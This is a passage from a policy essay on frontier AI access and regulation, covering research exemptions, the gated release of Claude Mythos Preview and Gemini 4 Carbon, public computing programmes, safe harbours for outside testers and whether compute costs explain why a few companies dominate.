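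The EU's research exemptions probably explain little of this advantage. If Article 55 clearly applied to in-house models, OpenAI would have to assess their risks and report serious incidents, but it could keep using them. The extra cost would be small compared with its spending on computing, and it already has to do most of the same work for any model it sells in the EU.

An exemption mainly gives a large company privacy and time. The company can use a model for months before any regulator in Brussels is entitled to know what the model can do, and outside scientists can't check the company's claims or learn from its mistakes. These are good reasons to narrow the exemption for commercial research, but narrowing it wouldn't give universities more computing chips.

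### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Companies can also limit a model to selected organisations. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

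Partners had to use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Without credits, the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Organisations couldn't sign up on their own through Amazon's cloud service. AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that its staff would contact those on an approved list.

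No university was among the launch partners. Some universities may have been in the larger group, but Anthropic chose its members for the software they maintained, so scientists who wanted to study the model itself had no obvious way to get access. Amazon and Anthropic gave priority to maintainers of widely used open-source code, which helped the small organisations among them, but other small developers had to wait. Willison, an independent programmer who writes about AI, supported the project but called the restriction bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners".

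On 2 June, Anthropic widened access to about 150 organisations beyond the roughly 50 initial partners, who had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By September a later version, Mythos 5.1, was available to approved Glasswing customers, vetted cyber defenders and some life-science researchers, according to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026). The life scientists applied through a programme run with the US government, and only US organisations could get access, which excluded biologists at organisations elsewhere, whatever their qualifications.

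Google held Gemini 4 Carbon back for a much shorter time, 13 days. It announced the model on 28 October, when Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index of model performance. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that only selected cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program could use it at first, while Google gathered feedback and improved its safeguards. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that Google had opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

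Carbon was also far cheaper. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a product listing, gives an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of Mythos Preview's price. A small research group could afford a serious experiment with Carbon, but might have struggled to pay for one with Mythos even if Anthropic had given it access.

### Law, security or commercial interest

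Legal requirements don't account for either restriction. In April the AI Office couldn't yet enforce the EU's duties, and California's SB 53 required disclosures but didn't ban the release of a dangerous model. Google took part in pre-release testing by the US government, but TrustList describes the process as voluntary.

Calling Mythos a "research preview" wouldn't have brought it under a research exemption either. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available for outsiders to use, and most partners were using Mythos to check their own software. If the model was above the compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report even with only 50 customers.

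Security explains much more of Anthropic's decision to give selected partners first access than commercial advantage does. A model that can find thousands of serious flaws is dangerous while those flaws are unpatched, so it makes sense to let the people responsible for the software use it first. The partners also included direct competitors such as Google and Microsoft, which Anthropic would have had little reason to help if it only wanted to get ahead commercially.

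But the companies still had a choice despite the security risks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 the best model yet at individual cyber tasks, and that it seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a full attack. OpenAI released it anyway, in the same month that Anthropic, with similar evidence, limited Mythos Preview to its partners. No public body reviewed either decision.

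Commercial interest may have played some part in the restriction. 9to5Mac (2026) noted that Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing a day after announcing plans to sell shares to the public, when news about a powerful and responsibly managed model would have been welcome. A company that is short of chips also has a reason to ration a model that is expensive to run. But the timing could be a coincidence, and Anthropic was giving away credits rather than selling to the highest bidder. Security seems to explain the original restriction better, while commercial interest may have influenced how long it lasted and who got access next.

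Restricting access to a model has the same effect on competition whatever the motive. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had at least eight weeks to learn what Mythos could do before Anthropic's main expansion. A smaller security firm outside the programme had to compete without the model. Thirteen days of privileged access to Carbon would have given Google's partners a much smaller lead. A time limit, or a published reason for each extension, would therefore reduce the unfairness without forcing a company to release a model before it has fixed the safeguards.

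### Public computing

One remedy is to give researchers access to public computers. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the consortium has 14 members, including four representatives of universities and national laboratories, three of labour organisations and three of public interest groups. It must send the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027, and the University of California would host the cluster if possible. But even the planning depends on the legislature providing money, and a plan alone would not give researchers any computing power.

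The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot led by the National Science Foundation, offers computing, data and training to researchers who lack the resources of a large company. The U.S. House of Representatives draft on federal duties for frontier developers would also make this programme permanent in law and open it to small companies, as Stringer (2026) explains in *The Great American AI Act*. In June he expected Congress to split the draft into several bills and perhaps pass a few provisions with the annual defence bill.

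Programmes like these are worthwhile, but they won't close the gap at the frontier. Empire AI Beta has 11 times the training capacity of the consortium's first machine, but it would have to be 44 times more powerful to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months. A much larger facility is due by the end of 2027, but companies will also have increased their computing capacity by then.

Public supercomputers are more useful for studying models than for competing with the companies that build them. Researchers can run a large open model on Empire AI Beta, examine its internal workings and test whether a safeguard works, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. This works only for models whose weights are public, which excludes the most capable closed models.

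### Protection and access for outside researchers

Independent researchers can examine a closed model only on the company's terms. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions may be breaking the company's rules, even if they plan to report the problem. The company could close their account or threaten to sue. Legal protection for good-faith testing, often called a safe harbour, would remove that threat if the researcher avoided harming others and reported what they found.

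A safe harbour for outside testers would cost very little and would help academics and small firms straight away. The RAISE Act will let members of the public report critical incidents to the state, but it doesn't protect an outside tester from the company whose model caused one. A safe harbour would have to exclude people who publish working attacks before the company can respond, and it might be hard to tell a careful tester from a criminal posing as one. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software raise the same problem, and companies have learned to work with them.

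Protection doesn't help someone who can't access the model, as with Mythos Preview. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that public bodies rather than developers should decide who can use the most capable models. Anyone could use models for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to register to use stronger ones, and controls would tighten as the models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and their use would be recorded. Auditors and people who test models for weaknesses would have access to both restricted tiers.

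Under this scheme, a scientist whom a company had turned away could apply to someone with no commercial stake in the decision. But vetting can also exclude people, because a public body worried about misuse would probably find it easier to approve a famous university than three graduates with a good idea. A right to use a model is also worth little to researchers who can't afford $125 per million tokens, so the scheme would need a small budget for credits, as well as a deadline for decisions. Access also shouldn't start until the developer has had a short time to repair safeguards, as Google did with Carbon.

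Toh and Jain would also stop developers from using a declared purpose to avoid controls. They write that "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". The EU, by contrast, can exempt a research model however capable it is.

Legislators could combine the two ideas by limiting research exemptions by scale. Anyone doing research below a set amount of compute would be exempt, whether at a university, a charity or a start-up. Researchers using more would be exempt only under controlled conditions. This would exempt nearly all academic work but cover large companies' in-house models. It would be fairer than New York's list of institutions, which leaves out independent laboratories and sets no limit for Empire AI. The limit would have to be lower for biological models, and officials would need the power to cover unusually capable small models, as DeepSeek's models and Evo 2 illustrate.

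### Whether the cost of computing is the real cause

A sceptic could reply that this makes little difference, because only a few large companies could afford to train frontier AI under any law. The timing supports this view. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 models from only 12 developers. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so a dozen developers already dominated the field before either took effect. Some companies may have held back because they knew the EU's rules were coming, but that can hardly explain why universities in New York or California didn't train such models.

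The sceptic is probably right about the main cause. That weakens the complaint that safety duties shut out small developers, since most of them could never have reached the thresholds. But it doesn't justify a generous exemption for large companies. If they would dominate anyway, they don't need relief from duties to do research, and the public has more reason to want outside checks on their models.

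If legal duties deter developers, an unusual number of training runs should end slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and companies might avoid selling models above it in the EU. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run ended 3% below the threshold, but one model could easily be there by chance. To separate the effect of the law from that of cost, regulators would need reliable compute figures for dozens of models, including some from before the EU adopted the threshold.

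As the cost of training a model with 10^25 FLOP falls, more companies should be able to afford it. If the number of companies training such models grows quickly where duties are light but not where they are strict, the law is probably keeping some out. Regulators could also ask developers to report what they spend on compliance and on training, which would replace guesses like the $5 million above with real figures.

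To find out whether exemptions encourage large companies to keep models to themselves, regulators would need to know when staff first used each model and when it was released. If the gap between those dates grew after August 2026, mainly among companies that sell in the EU, that would suggest they were delaying releases to avoid duties. It wouldn't be proof, because companies also delay models for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

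New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts universities in the state from its duties when they do AI research. If those universities train no frontier models between that date and the opening of Empire AI's larger facility, the act can't be the reason.
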